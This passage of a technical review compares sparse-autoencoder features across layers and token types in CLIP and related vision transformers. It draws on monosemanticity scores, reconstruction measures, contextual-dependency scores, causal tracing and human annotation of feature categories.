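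The post-projection output scores slightly below layers 22 and 23 with both DINOv2 and CLIP ViT-B as the encoder. This is some evidence that the choice of encoder doesn't explain the result, because CLIP ViT-B, like the model under study, learned to match images with captions and so might be expected to give the output higher scores.

SigLIP's average is also highest at the last layer, but it rises later than CLIP's. For BatchTopK SAEs with an expansion factor of 4, scored with CLIP ViT-B, the averages are 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 after layers 11, 16 and 21, and 0.62 at the last layer. SigLIP's SAEs take patch tokens as input, so the difference from CLIP could be due to the tokens as much as to the model.

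### Does the projection make features less monosemantic?

The difference between layer 23 and the post-projection output is small enough that the set-up could have caused it. Dictionary size is one possible cause, because an SAE on the projected output has a quarter fewer features at the same expansion factor. The averages for BatchTopK SAEs under DINOv2 allow a rough check of this.

| Expansion factor | Features, layer 23 | Average, layer 23 | Features, output | Average, output |
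|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.15 | 768 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 0.18 | 1,536 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 0.20 | 3,072 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 8,192 | 0.21 | 6,144 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 16,384 | 0.20 | 12,288 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 65,536 | 0.17 | 49,152 | 0.13 |

The output's SAE averages 0.19 with 3,072 features. Layer 23's averages 0.18 with 2,048 features and 0.20 with 4,096, so the two would score about the same at equal width. The output's SAE with 1,536 features would also score about the same as a layer 23 SAE of that width. So for narrow SAEs, width explains the whole difference between the output and layer 23.

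It does not explain the difference in wide autoencoders. The output averages 0.16 with 12,288 features, while layer 23 averages 0.21 with fewer features and 0.20 with more.

Reconstruction quality is a second possible explanation. All the SAEs have the same $K$, but at an expansion factor of 16, the SAE on the output captures 78.6% of the variance, while the one on layer 23 captures 76.0%. The output SAE could reach 76.0% with fewer active features, and SAEs with fewer active features score higher. The preprint tests this on the output with Matryoshka SAEs.

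| $K$ | Variance explained | Average score, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |

(The preprint gives the expansion factor of these SAEs as 16, but the row for $K$ = 20 matches its results for an expansion factor of 1.)

Between $K$ = 10 and $K$ = 20, each additional active feature adds about 0.6 percentage points of variance explained and lowers the average score by 0.003. Lowering $K$ from 20 to 16 on the output would therefore roughly equalise the reconstruction and raise the average score from 0.16 to about 0.17, still below layer 23's 0.20. The estimate is crude because the rates come from a much narrower dictionary of another type, but the difference in reconstruction seems too small to explain the gap in scores.

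The type of SAE matters more. In Matryoshka SAEs, the averages for layer 23 and the output differ by at most 0.01 at every expansion factor, and the output's average is slightly higher at factors 4 and 64. If the projection itself made features less monosemantic, scores should drop in both types.

I think that the projection has little effect on this score and that wide BatchTopK SAEs happen to do somewhat worse on the output. The standard deviations in the preprint measure the spread across features, not across training runs, so it is also unclear how much an average would change if someone trained the same SAE again.

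A difference in dictionary size can't explain the large increase from layer 11 to layer 22, because the four residual-stream points have the same dimension and so their dictionaries are equal in size. The increase also appears in both SAE types, at every width and with both image encoders.

### Vector length as a hidden difference

*Size Doesn't Matter* gives another reason why the same $K$ can have different effects in practice. An SAE's encoder computes an inner product, which grows with both the activation vector's length and its alignment with the feature. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest activations in the whole batch, so longer vectors get more of the available features regardless of their content.

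For example, if two class tokens lie in the same direction from the SAE's offset but one is twice as far away, the farther token's activations before the cut-off are all twice as large. It could then keep 27 features while the other keeps 13, with the batch average still at 20. CLIP's next layer normalisation removes most of the difference in length before the model uses the vectors.

This matters for comparisons between layers because vector lengths can vary more at one layer than at another. Unlike the residual stream, the post-projection output comes after a normalisation, so the effect could differ on the two sides of the projection. Images do not compete with each other in an ordinary TopK SAE, so training one at each point would show how much of the difference is due to the batch-wide limit.

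### Features that a whole-image encoder undervalues

A more serious problem for comparing early and late layers is that DINOv2 and CLIP ViT-B each summarise a whole image in one vector, which mostly reflects what the image shows. A feature that responds to stripes might be active on a zebra, a shirt and an awning. A person would name it immediately, but the three images have little else in common, so their similarities would be low and the feature would score close to the baseline.

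A low average after layer 11 may therefore mean either that the features respond to unrelated things or that they respond to colours, textures and shapes that occur in many kinds of scene. If features that respond to these are more common in early layers, the score will rise with depth even if features are equally coherent at every layer.

One way to find out is to compute the similarities from an early layer of the image encoder, where vectors reflect texture more than object category. Another is to crop each image to the region that activates the feature, but this is difficult for a class-token SAE, which has one activation for the whole image. A judge that can recognise stripes as a theme would also help.

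### Sorting images with GPT-4o

In *CLIP ViT L scope*, Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal used such a judge on their SAEs for eight layers of the LAION-2B version of CLIP. They trained the SAEs on all tokens, but the test uses only the class token's activations.

They passed 500,000 images through each SAE and recorded the activations of the first 2,048 features. From the features that were active on at least 10 images, they took the first 100 and formed 500 random pairs. For each pair, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a grid of nine top-activating images for each feature and one more image that activated only one of the two. The task was to match the extra image to its grid, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

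| Layer | Share of features active on 10 or more images | Sorting accuracy | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | none | 0.763 |
| 5 | 0.3% | none | 0.665 |
| 8 | 1.1% | none | 0.642 |
| 11 | 4.2% | 73.3% | 0.674 |
| 14 | 7.9% | 74.3% | 0.689 |
| 17 | 14.8% | 86.9% | 0.731 |
| 20 | 20.4% | 91.5% | 0.706 |
| 22 | 15.9% | 86.4% | 0.684 |

The first three layers have no accuracy score because too few features were active on the class token. After layer 2, only two of the 2,048 features were active on it. Fewer than 0.1% of features at any layer were dead, meaning they went 10 million samples without activating on any token, so most of the features that were inactive on the class token must be active on patch tokens.

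For layer 11, 4.15% of 2,048 is 85 features, fewer than the 100 the procedure requires. Layer 11's accuracy may therefore come from a smaller pool than the others.

*CLIP-Scope?*, a short write-up of the results, calls layer 20 the most monosemantic and suggests it as an alternative to layer 22, which earlier work used more often. It also warns that none of its findings have been shown rigorously. The gap of about five percentage points between layer 20 and its neighbours would be roughly two and a half standard errors if the 500 trials were independent, but they are not, because each of the 100 features appears in about ten pairs. Layer 20's lead is therefore suggestive at best, while the gap of more than 12 points between layers 14 and 17 is much harder to explain by chance.

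Unlike the monosemanticity score, the sorting test only requires GPT-4o to tell two features apart. A vague feature can therefore pass if its partner is about something completely different. Precise features can fail when they are paired with similar ones, for example if a dictionary has a separate, coherent feature for each of ten dog breeds.

Features from late layers do better than those from layer 11 on both measures, but the improvement appears at different depths. Sorting accuracy is already high at layer 17, where the average monosemanticity score is still close to the baseline. We would expect this if many features at layer 17 had a theme that GPT-4o could recognise but a whole-image vector could not capture. The difference is not strong evidence for that explanation, because the two studies used different CLIP models and trained their SAEs on different tokens. The sorting test also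 left out features that rarely fire on the class token, and these may be the worst ones.

Pach and colleagues have no SAEs between layers 17 and 22, so their scores cannot show whether there is a peak at layer 20.

### Overlap between features

Features in a dictionary can each be monosemantic and still duplicate one another. The preprint tests for this on the post-projection output, using a Matryoshka SAE with 12,288 features. For every pair of features, it compares each feature's 16 most activating training images. About 16,000 of the 75.4 million pairs share at least one image, and 20 pairs have a Jaccard index above 0.5, meaning they share at least 11 of the 16.

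The first number does little to support the paper's conclusion that the concepts are highly unique. If we gave every feature 16 random images from ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million, about 15,000 pairs of features would still share at least one image, almost the same number as for the real features.

Two features for the same concept could also have different top images. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training images for a typical category, such as koalas. If the top 16 images for each of two koala features were drawn at random from these, the two sets would have no image in common about 80% of the time. The 20 pairs with a large overlap are almost certainly duplicates, but the test would miss many others.

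Comparing activations over all images, instead of only the top 16, would find more of these duplicates. The comparison would also have to cover the other attachment points to show whether the projection makes a dictionary more or less redundant.

### Comparing reconstruction between layers

Reconstruction quality doesn't give a stable ranking either, because the order changes with the expansion factor. Among the BatchTopK SAEs of Pach and colleagues with an expansion factor of 1, the one after layer 11 captures the most variance (74.7%) and the one after layer 23 the least (67.2%). With an expansion factor of 64, the layer 11 SAE captures 73.5% and the layer 23 SAE 76.8%. The SAE on the post-projection output rises from 70.1% to 79.1%, the highest at that expansion factor.

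A larger dictionary thus helps a lot at the end of the network but not at all in the middle. This is probably because the late class token varies in many specific ways, such as the kind of animal in the picture, and each needs its own feature but is absent from most images. If the variation after layer 11 is present in nearly every image, a larger dictionary does not help while only 20 features can be active at once.

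Studies also define variance explained differently. The Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* uses the standard definition,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n \lVert v_n - \hat v_n\rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert v_n - \bar v\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar v$ is the mean vector of the dataset. Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal instead compute a ratio for each vector and then average the ratios. Their denominator is the spread of the vector's own 1,024 coordinates around their mean. On raw activations, this can give an SAE credit for reproducing whatever all the vectors have in common.

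They normalised the activations first, which removes most of this problem. Their mean squared errors, between 261 and 358, fit the reported ratios only if a vector's total variance is about 1,000, which is roughly what 1,024 coordinates of unit variance would give. We can therefore approximate the standard $R^2$ as $1 - \text{error}/1024$. This gives 0.738 for layer 2 and 0.745 for layer 17, whereas their measure gives 0.763 and 0.731. The best-reconstructed layer therefore depends on the definition, even though the errors are the same.

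The normalisation also makes their numbers hard to compare with those of Pach and colleagues. Once every coordinate has the same variance, an SAE has to reconstruct originally small coordinates as accurately as large ones, whereas in the raw residual stream a few high-variance coordinates can dominate $R^2$.

An average over all tokens also hides differences within the image. Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal found that errors were lower for patches near the edge of the picture than for those in the middle throughout training. They suggest that the middle contains more information because foreground objects are usually there.

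### Testing what the reconstruction preserves

Variance explained weights all variation equally, so it doesn't show whether the variance an SAE misses is essential to CLIP or unused. An SAE that misses 5% of the variance could harm the model more than one that misses 25%. A substitution test measures this harm directly by replacing the activations at one point with the SAE's reconstruction, running the rest of the model and recording how much the loss increases.

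The increase in loss alone is misleading if the SAEs are attached to different components. Suppose CLIP has a loss of 1.0 on batches of 1,000 image-caption pairs. Replacing the class token's final residual state with a reconstruction raises the loss to 1.3, and replacing the output of one MLP with a reconstruction raises it to 1.05. The smaller increase doesn't mean the MLP's SAE is better, because replacing that MLP's output with zeros only raises the loss to 1.1, since the rest of the residual stream is intact. Replacing the class token's final residual state with zeros would make all images look the same and raise the loss to about 6.9, the value for guessing among 1,000 captions.

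A fairer measure is the share of the damage that the SAE avoids:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}} .$$

In the example it is 50% for the MLP and 95% for the residual stream, so the order is reversed.

This ratio is undefined for patch tokens after the final block, because CLIP discards them and $L_{\text{removed}}$ therefore equals $L_{\text{original}}$. In earlier layers, the remaining blocks may correct or amplify an SAE's errors, so two SAEs with the same $R^2$ can have very different effects on the loss. The ratio measures how well an SAE preserves CLIP's behaviour, which an SAE can do perfectly with features that nobody can interpret.

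### What to hold equal

A comparison between two attachment points ideally changes nothing but the point. In practice, keeping one quantity equal makes another one differ.

| Held equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Expansion factor | Dictionary size, if the activations have different dimensions |
| Dictionary size | Expansion factor: 12,288 features are a factor of 12 in the residual stream and 16 after the projection |
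| Dictionary size and L0 | Variance explained |
| Dictionary size and variance explained | L0 |
| Number of training images | Number of training vectors: one class token but 256 patch tokens per image |
| Number of training vectors | Number and variety of images |

When comparing lists of features, it is better to match dictionary size than expansion factor, because the average score and the chance of finding a feature with a perfect score both change with the number of features.

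Whether to compare attachment points at equal L0 or at equal variance explained depends on the question. At equal L0, a reader has the same number of active features to look at per image, but those features may leave out more of the activation at one point than at another. Matching variance explained removes that difference, though one point may then have a longer list of active features. Because the monosemanticity score rises as fewer features are active, matching variance explained favours points that need fewer features to explain the same variance.

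SAEs usually cannot be matched on both the average number of active features and the variance they capture. Once the activations, the type of SAE, the dictionary size and the average number of active features are fixed, training determines the variance captured. The token type cannot always be matched either. CLIP's training gives a meaning to the projected class token but not to projected patch tokens, so a comparison across the projection has to use the class token.

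One way to avoid this choice is to train SAEs with several values of $K$ at each point, keeping the dictionary size, training images and token type the same, and plot the average score against the variance explained. If one point's curve lies above another's throughout, the result does not depend on a particular $K$. Training each SAE several times from different random starts would show how large a gap between the curves could arise by chance. Pach and colleagues varied $K$ only on the post-projection output and used a single value at each of the other four points, so their results provide only one such curve.

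## Class token against patch tokens

An SAE on the residual stream can take the class token, the patch tokens or both as input. Features learned from the two kinds of token differ in how many are active at once, how much of the image they depend on and how reliable their location is.

### Active features per token

Joseph and colleagues counted the active features in their ReLU SAEs on the residual stream of CLIP ViT-B/32, which has 49 patch tokens and a class token. Each SAE had 49,152 features, of which 300 to 700 were active at a time on patch tokens. Patches in the middle of the image had more active features than patches near the edge, even after the last block. This fits with the higher reconstruction errors that Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal found for central patches.

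The class token had few active features in the early layers and many more from around layers 6 and 7 onward. The architecture makes some increase inevitable but does not determine how deep in the network it happens.

Joseph and colleagues compared CLIP with the language model GPT-2 small, using published SAEs for GPT-2's residual stream. These averaged 20 to 50 active features per token, close to the class token's count in CLIP's early layers. The paper reports 3 to 14 times as many active features on patch tokens as on GPT-2's tokens. (Ranges of 300 to 700 for patch tokens and 20 to 50 for GPT-2 give ratios of 6 to 35, so some of these figures must be approximate.) *Prisma* (2025), which presents a toolkit with more than 80 SAEs for CLIP, DINO and video transformers, also concludes that vision representations are less sparse than those of language models.

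An image patch plausibly needs more features than a language token. A patch in ViT-B/32 covers 32 by 32 pixels and can contain several objects, textures and colours, while a language token is a word or part of one. But the GPT-2 SAEs came from a separate project with its own training settings, which have a large effect on L0.

### What the penalty contributes

A simplified case shows how an SAE's L1 penalty determines which features are active. Suppose a feature's decoder direction has unit length and is perpendicular to all the others. If the input contains an amount $c$ of that direction and the feature has activation $f$, its part of the training loss is

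$$(c-f)^2 + \lambda f .$$

The best non-negative value is $f = \max(0,\, c - \lambda/2)$, so the feature is active only if $c$ exceeds $\lambda/2$. If a token contains four directions in amounts 3, 1, 0.4 and 0.1, two features are active when $\lambda = 1$ (a threshold of 0.5) and three are active when $\lambda = 0.5$ (a threshold of 0.25). Real decoder directions overlap, but the trade-off is similar.

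The appendix to Joseph and colleagues' paper shows how large this effect is in practice. It lists SAEs with different penalties, though these were trained on MLP outputs in layers 0 to 5 instead of the residual stream.

| Layer | $\lambda$ | Variance explained | L0, all tokens | L0, class token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 89.2% | 57 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.00001 | 98.7% | 598 | 36 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 77.7% | 417 | 7 |
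| 3 | 0.00001 | 98.2% | 1,978 | 629 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 76.8% | 368 | 31 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 98.3% | 1,841 | 1,285 |

At layer 0, a tenfold smaller penalty raises the average from 57 to 598, and even 57 is slightly above the GPT-2 range. The gap between CLIP and GPT-2 is therefore hard to interpret unless the SAEs reconstruct their inputs equally well.

The penalty also changes the ratio of active features between token types. At layer 5, the average token has 12 times as many active features as the class token under the larger penalty, but only 1.4 times as many under the smaller one. The class token still has fewer active features than the average token in every SAE in the appendix. Its count is much higher at layer 5 than at layer 0 under both penalties, but under the smaller penalty it already exceeds 1,100 at layer 4. The class token's shift at layers 6 and 7 in the residual stream might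 therefore come earlier or later with a different penalty.

Vector length, like the penalty, affects how many features are active. If the token in the example were twice as long, its amounts would be 6, 2, 0.8 and 0.2, and three features would pass the threshold of 0.5. Joseph and colleagues note that the class token has a low norm, or length, at layer 0, which could explain part of its low count there. The class token also supplies only one in 50 training vectors, so the dictionary mostly fits patches.

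A fairer comparison would measure L0 and variance explained separately for each token type, then compare L0 at equal variance explained. A TopK SAE can't show a difference in L0 between token types because its L0 is fixed.

*Prisma* reports that replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction can improve a model's performance, especially for class tokens in deeper layers. Some of what these SAEs leave out of the late class token may therefore be noise for the task.

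### High-norm patch tokens

Many vision transformers produce a few patch tokens with vectors far longer than the rest. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) summarises what Timothée Darcet and colleagues found about these tokens in 2023. They tend to appear on patches that contain little information, such as plain background, and the class token attends to them strongly. It is hard to predict a patch's position or reconstruct its pixels from one of these tokens, but a classifier given only one of them does well at identifying what the whole image shows. The network seems to use these tokens to store information about the whole image.

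Patch tokens with unusually large norms can dominate SAE training because the loss uses squared error. A token with ten times the norm of the others contributes 100 times as much to the loss at the same relative error. If 2% of tokens were that large, they would account for about two thirds of the total loss. Training would then favour features that reconstruct these tokens over features that represent what the patches contain.

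Ro and colleagues measured how well their SAEs reconstruct high-norm patch tokens in three of OpenAI's CLIP encoders: ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 and ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels. They used BatchTopK SAEs with $K$ set to 30 and called a patch token an outlier if its norm exceeded 60 in ViT-B/16 or 100 in the other two. Outliers had 13 to 16 active features on average, about half as many as the average token, yet the SAEs left only 2% to 4% of their variance unexplained, compared with 10% to 18% for all tokens.

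Based on length alone, we would expect the opposite, since a batch-wide limit favours long vectors. Outliers probably share a few very strong directions, so a handful of features with huge activations can rebuild most of the vector. The remaining error may still matter, because it could include much of what distinguishes one image from another. The cosine similarity between outliers and their reconstructions is about 0.999, which leaves an error of at least 4% of the vector's length, or more than 4 units on a vector of length 100.

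In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) subtract the mean from patch activations and scale each vector to unit length before training. This gives every patch equal weight in the loss, but outliers still influence the dictionary through their number and unusual directions.

Training a separate SAE on the unusual tokens seems less promising. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) tried this on DINOv2, using one SAE for outliers and another for register tokens, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch and give the model another place to store global information. Both SAEs reached a cosine similarity of only about 0.63, lower than for SAEs trained on full sets of tokens, and their features were active slightly more often. Ro and colleagues report 0.999 for outliers in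 a larger DINOv2, but the two results are hard to compare, partly because all outliers share a large component, which can by itself make the cosine on raw vectors high.

### Features that move when the image shifts

If some patch tokens store information about the whole image, a dictionary trained on patch tokens should contain features that depend on more than their own patch. Ro and colleagues propose finding these features with the Contextual Dependency Score (CDS), which measures how much a feature's activations change when a patch's surroundings change slightly but its pixels do not.

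For a model with a grid of $p$ by $p$ patches, the calculation works as follows.

1. Find the five images that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Resize each image to $p+1$ patches per side and cut out two crops of $p$ by $p$ patches, one from the top left and one from the bottom right. The crops share $(p-1)^2$ patches with identical pixels. Each shared patch has a different position embedding in the two crops, and the crops have different patches along their edges.
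3. Run the model and the SAE on both crops, and record the feature's activations on the shared patches. Scale each of the two maps so that it sums to 1.
4. Compute the earth mover's distance (EMD) between the maps. This is the least work needed to turn one map into the other, where work is the amount of activation moved times the distance in patches.

The score is the average distance over the five images, divided by the diagonal of the shared grid:

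$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5\,(p-1)\sqrt 2}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathrm{EMD}\big(M_{j,1}^{(m)},\, M_{j,2}^{(m)}\big).$$

ViT-L/14 has a 16 by 16 grid, so the two crops share a 15 by 15 grid with a diagonal of 21.2. A feature that stays on a parrot's beak in both crops scores 0. If all its activation moves to a patch six steps away, that image contributes 6/21.2, or 0.28.

Ro and colleagues trained the SAEs on four random patch tokens per image from the final layer, with an expansion factor of 32. In all three CLIP encoders, most features form one large group with low scores, while several smaller groups have high scores. The researchers set a threshold between the low and high scores that corresponds to an average movement of 2.6 patches in ViT-B/16 and 4.2 in the other two encoders. The table also gives each group's average activation on ordinary and outlier tokens.

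| Encoder | CDS threshold | Share of features above it | High-CDS group, ordinary / outlier tokens | Low-CDS group, ordinary / outlier tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.14 | 29% | 1.7 / 83.5 | 31.5 / 10.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.20 | 15% | 2.7 / 171.6 | 52.4 / 25.4 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 px | 0.13 | 32% | 8.9 / 173.7 | 50.9 / 89.3 |

High-CDS features are thus mostly features of outlier tokens, and the outliers also move between crops. Ro and colleagues compared the final layer's attention from the class token in the two crops. In ViT-L/14, the attention to outliers moved by 4.4 patches on average, compared with 1.3 for the attention to other patches. Up to a third of a patch-trained dictionary may therefore represent where the network happened to store global information. The distinction is less clear in the 336-pixel model because low-CDS features are also strongly active on outliers.

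The researchers tested what each group contributes by subtracting its part of the reconstruction from the patch tokens and training linear classifiers on the rest. Segmentation, which labels every pixel, got much worse without the low-CDS group. In ViT-L/14, removing that group lowered the score on the ADE20K dataset from 26.7 to 13.9, while removing the high-CDS group lowered it only to 26.4. ImageNet accuracy was less affected.

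| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy, original | Without high-CDS features | Without low-CDS features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.8% | 75.5% | 64.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 80.8% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| ViT-L/14, 336 px | 80.7% | 82.1% | 82.9% |

The segmentation results are good evidence that low-CDS features carry local detail, but the size of the drop is harder to interpret. The low-CDS group contains 68% to 85% of the features and most of the activation on ordinary tokens, so removing it would probably hurt segmentation whatever those features represented. Removing random features with the same total activation would be a fairer control. The classifiers also don't show what CLIP itself uses, since CLIP discards the patch tokens after its last block.

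The CDS measures how much the location of a feature's activity changes between two crops, which is different from how much of the image the feature depends on. A feature for beach scenes that is equally active on every patch would score 0 because its map is the same in both crops, even though it depends on the whole picture. A feature that always fires on a dog's ear but relies on information from the rest of the dog to identify it would also score 0. A high CDS is therefore good evidence that a feature depends on context, but a low CDS does not prove that it is local.

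Ro and colleagues found similar groups in DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and the supervised vision transformer DeiT3. These comparisons mostly use late layers, and the chosen layer differs between models, so it is still unknown how the share of high-CDS features changes with depth.

### Where a feature fires and what makes it fire

A common way to interpret a patch-token feature is to overlay its activations on the image as a heatmap and look at the brightest patches. This assumes that the evidence for the feature is in the patches where it fires, but after several layers of attention, the evidence may come from anywhere in the image.

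Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, tested the assumption with an SAE for each layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14. They used a method called AttnLRP to trace a feature's activation on one token back through the SAE's encoder and the transformer to the input patches. AttnLRP divides the activation among the inputs of each layer in turn, including the inputs to attention. This produces a second heatmap, which shows how much each input patch contributed to the activation.

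Their "despair" feature is most active on a patch of bare floor. The second heatmap instead highlights spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature fires only when pills appear with a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the brightest patch might conclude that the feature detects floors.

The traced contributions are estimates, so Han and colleagues checked them with an insertion test. They started with a blank image, added the original patches one at a time and recorded how quickly the feature's activation returned. Adding patches in order of their traced contributions restored the activation much faster than adding the most active patches first. This held across the layers they tested, with a modest gain even for features that fire on the patches that contain their evidence. One weakness of the test is that a mostly blank image is unlike anything in CLIP's training data,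 so the features may behave differently on it.

Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand and counted those whose brightest patches did not match the traced evidence. Such features were rare before layer 9, and the few they found were active only on the class token, which has no location in the image. The share of these features rose sharply in later layers and peaked at about 14% in layer 22, with examples such as "knight in armour" and "three".

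With a sample of 100 features, the 14% estimate has an uncertainty range of roughly 8% to 22%. The sample may also be unrepresentative. The SAEs are Matryoshka SAEs, and if their features are ordered in nested groups, the first 100 are the most general in the dictionary. General features may well depend on more of the image than specific ones, in which case 14% would be too high for the whole dictionary.

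In early layers, heatmaps of patch-token features show fairly reliably which part of the image caused a feature. In late layers, they show where the network stores the feature, and finding its cause requires tracing or a test on the image itself. One simple test is to cover the brightest patch. If the feature then appears just as strongly somewhere else, its cause was probably not in that patch.

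These features are not necessarily the high-CDS ones, which make up 15% of the dictionary for ViT-L/14. The "despair" feature, for example, could have a low CDS if it always activated on the same patch of floor. Computing both measures for the same features would show how much the two groups overlap.

### What CFM gains from patch tokens

An advantage of patch tokens over a pooled image vector is that their features come with locations. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, use this to build a dictionary that can explain segmentation and captioning as well as classification. Their SAE has 8,192 features, with 12 active per patch on average. Its inputs are final-layer patch vectors from CLIP ViT-B/16, which have 512 dimensions, the same as CLIP's shared space with text. CLIP's training never compares patch vectors with captions directly, and Wittenmayer and colleagues describe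 the raw patch vectors as noisy.

One method smooths the patch vectors before training the sparse autoencoder. A small convolutional layer predicts which patches would have similar representations in DINO, a model trained without captions. The method then replaces each patch vector with a weighted average over similar patches. In a photograph of a boat, for instance, the patches of the sail would end up with nearly the same vector.

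Wittenmayer and colleagues compared CFM with the pooled-vector SAEs of Rao and colleagues and of Zaigrajew and colleagues on images with hand-labelled regions. They measured locality, the Jaccard index between a labelled region and the best-matching feature in each image, and consistency, which requires the same feature to match a label across images. On COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday scenes, CFM reached a locality of 44.5, compared with 17.9 and 20.0 for the other two. Pooled features have no locations, so the researchers had to trace them back to pixels, and part of the gap may come from the tracing method.

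The paper also reports what happens without the smoothing, using SAEs trained on ImageNet.

| Measure | With smoothing | Without smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, average of eight benchmarks | 41.4 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.8% | 77.7% |
| Locality, COCO-Stuff | 44.3 | 44.6 |
| Consistency, COCO-Stuff | 13.2 | 8.1 |
| Impurity, COCO-Stuff (lower is better) | 0.536 | 0.449 |

Locality hardly changes without smoothing, so it comes from using patch tokens. Consistency depends on smoothing. Without it, CFM scores 8.1, about the same as the better of the two pooled-vector SAEs at 7.9. Impurity, which measures how widely a feature's activation spreads over different labelled regions, is better without smoothing, possibly because averaging spreads some activation across object boundaries.

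The segmentation gain also comes from the smoothing, not the SAE. CLIP-DINOiser, whose smoothing CFM uses, scores 41.4 without an SAE, while MaskCLIP, which uses unsmoothed patch vectors, scores 27.1. The SAE preserves the quality of its input and makes it easier to explain.

Training on patches also lets researchers tell whether two features belong to the same object. In a pooled vector, features for "cow" and "field" are often active together because cows stand in fields. On patch tokens, they are usually active in different places. Wittenmayer and colleagues can therefore link a part or subtype to a more general concept when their features are active on the same patches.

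CFM's features are a poor guide to what CLIP's own patch tokens contain, because DINO influenced which patches have similar vectors. Comparing CLIP's class token with its patch tokens would require an SAE trained on the unsmoothed vectors.

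## Human annotation and labelled categories at each depth

Automatic scores can show that a feature's images resemble one another, but not what they have in common. People have to look at the features and sort them to find out which kinds each layer has. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) does this for three 12-block models: a supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 ViT-B/14. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, using all tokens of ImageNet images, and annotated 200 features per layer.

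That came to 6,600 features, which implies 11 layers per model. The paper's layer labels run from 0 to 10, so if layer 0 is the first block, the study covers every layer except the last.

### Blind ratings of features and neurons

A feature from an early layer may fire on a single patch of an image, in which case the whole image does little to explain why. The researchers therefore displayed each feature's most activating patches alongside its most activating images, with class labels and an estimate of which output classes the feature favours.

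The researchers first used these displays to compare SAE features with raw neurons. For each layer, they drew 640 displays at random from both kinds and rated them without knowing which was which. A display scored 1 if the rater found it interpretable, 0.5 for "maybe" and 0 if not. Their own familiarity with the field could have biased these ratings, so they also recruited 16 students with no specialist knowledge of it.

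Both groups rated features as clearly more interpretable than neurons at every layer. Ratings were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. The researchers attribute the dip to abstract features that take effort to recognise, such as one for the space between two objects and one for vanishing points.

The students may not have had time for that effort. Each spent about two hours on the task. If they split the 7,040 displays for one model among themselves, each had 440, with about 16 seconds for each one. Part of the dip could therefore come from patterns that the students missed but a more patient rater would have found.

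### Feature types by layer

The researchers then used the same displays to sort the 200 features per layer into categories. These are the eight categories for features with a recognisable type.

| Category | What the top patches or images share |
|---|---|
| Line | A straight or curved line within a patch |
| Shape | A distinct geometric shape, such as a circle, within a patch |
| Colour | A consistent colour or an abrupt change of colour |
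| Texture | A repeating texture or pattern |
| Object | A concrete thing or part of one, such as the sky or a dog's nose |
| Semantic | A high-level concept, even if no single word describes it |
| Background | Everything in the image except the main object |
| Positional | A fixed location, whatever the image shows |

Three more categories are for features with a clear pattern that fits none of the earlier categories, features that respond to several unrelated things, and features with no visible pattern.

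Features for colours, lines and other simple attributes are most common in the early layers, while features for objects and other high-level concepts become more prominent in later ones. The paper charts each category's share but gives no percentages in the text. Small differences between neighbouring layers are weak evidence of a real change, because with 200 features per layer, sampling error alone could make a category with a true share of 20% appear anywhere between about 14% and 26%.

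Individual features illustrate the change. In layer 0 of the supervised ViT, one feature responds to L-shaped corners that fit the patch grid, but not to the same corners split across several patches. A feature in layer 5 of the same model fires on the foreheads of many kinds of animals, even though these look quite different. In CLIP, a layer 7 feature responds to devices with buttons, including a mobile phone and an oscilloscope.

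### Curve and position detectors

The researchers could test two types of feature without relying on an annotator's description. One type was curve detectors, which are well known from convolutional networks. The annotators had found similar features in the second layer of the supervised ViT. To test them, the researchers generated images with a curve in each patch, varying the angle and curvature, and plotted each feature's highest activation at every angle.

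Each detector responded to a specific angle, and together they covered the full circle. This is good evidence that they respond to curves and not just to lines. A detector for horizontal lines should respond about equally to the top and bottom of a circle, which would give two peaks half a turn apart.

To find position detectors, the researchers measured how much a feature's activity depends on where a patch is. Let $f_p$ be the share of images in which the feature is active at position $p$, $f$ its average over all $T$ positions, and

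$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right].$$

This quantity is the mutual information between a feature's activity and position. It is zero if the feature is equally likely to fire at every position, and the researchers counted a feature as a position detector if its mutual information exceeded 0.05.

ViT-B/16 has a 14 by 14 grid of patches. A feature that always fires in one column and never elsewhere has a mutual information of 0.26, using natural logarithms, which easily passes the threshold. A feature that always fires on one patch and never elsewhere reaches only 0.03. The threshold would therefore exclude the most precise detector possible, because a feature that rarely fires can't have high mutual information.

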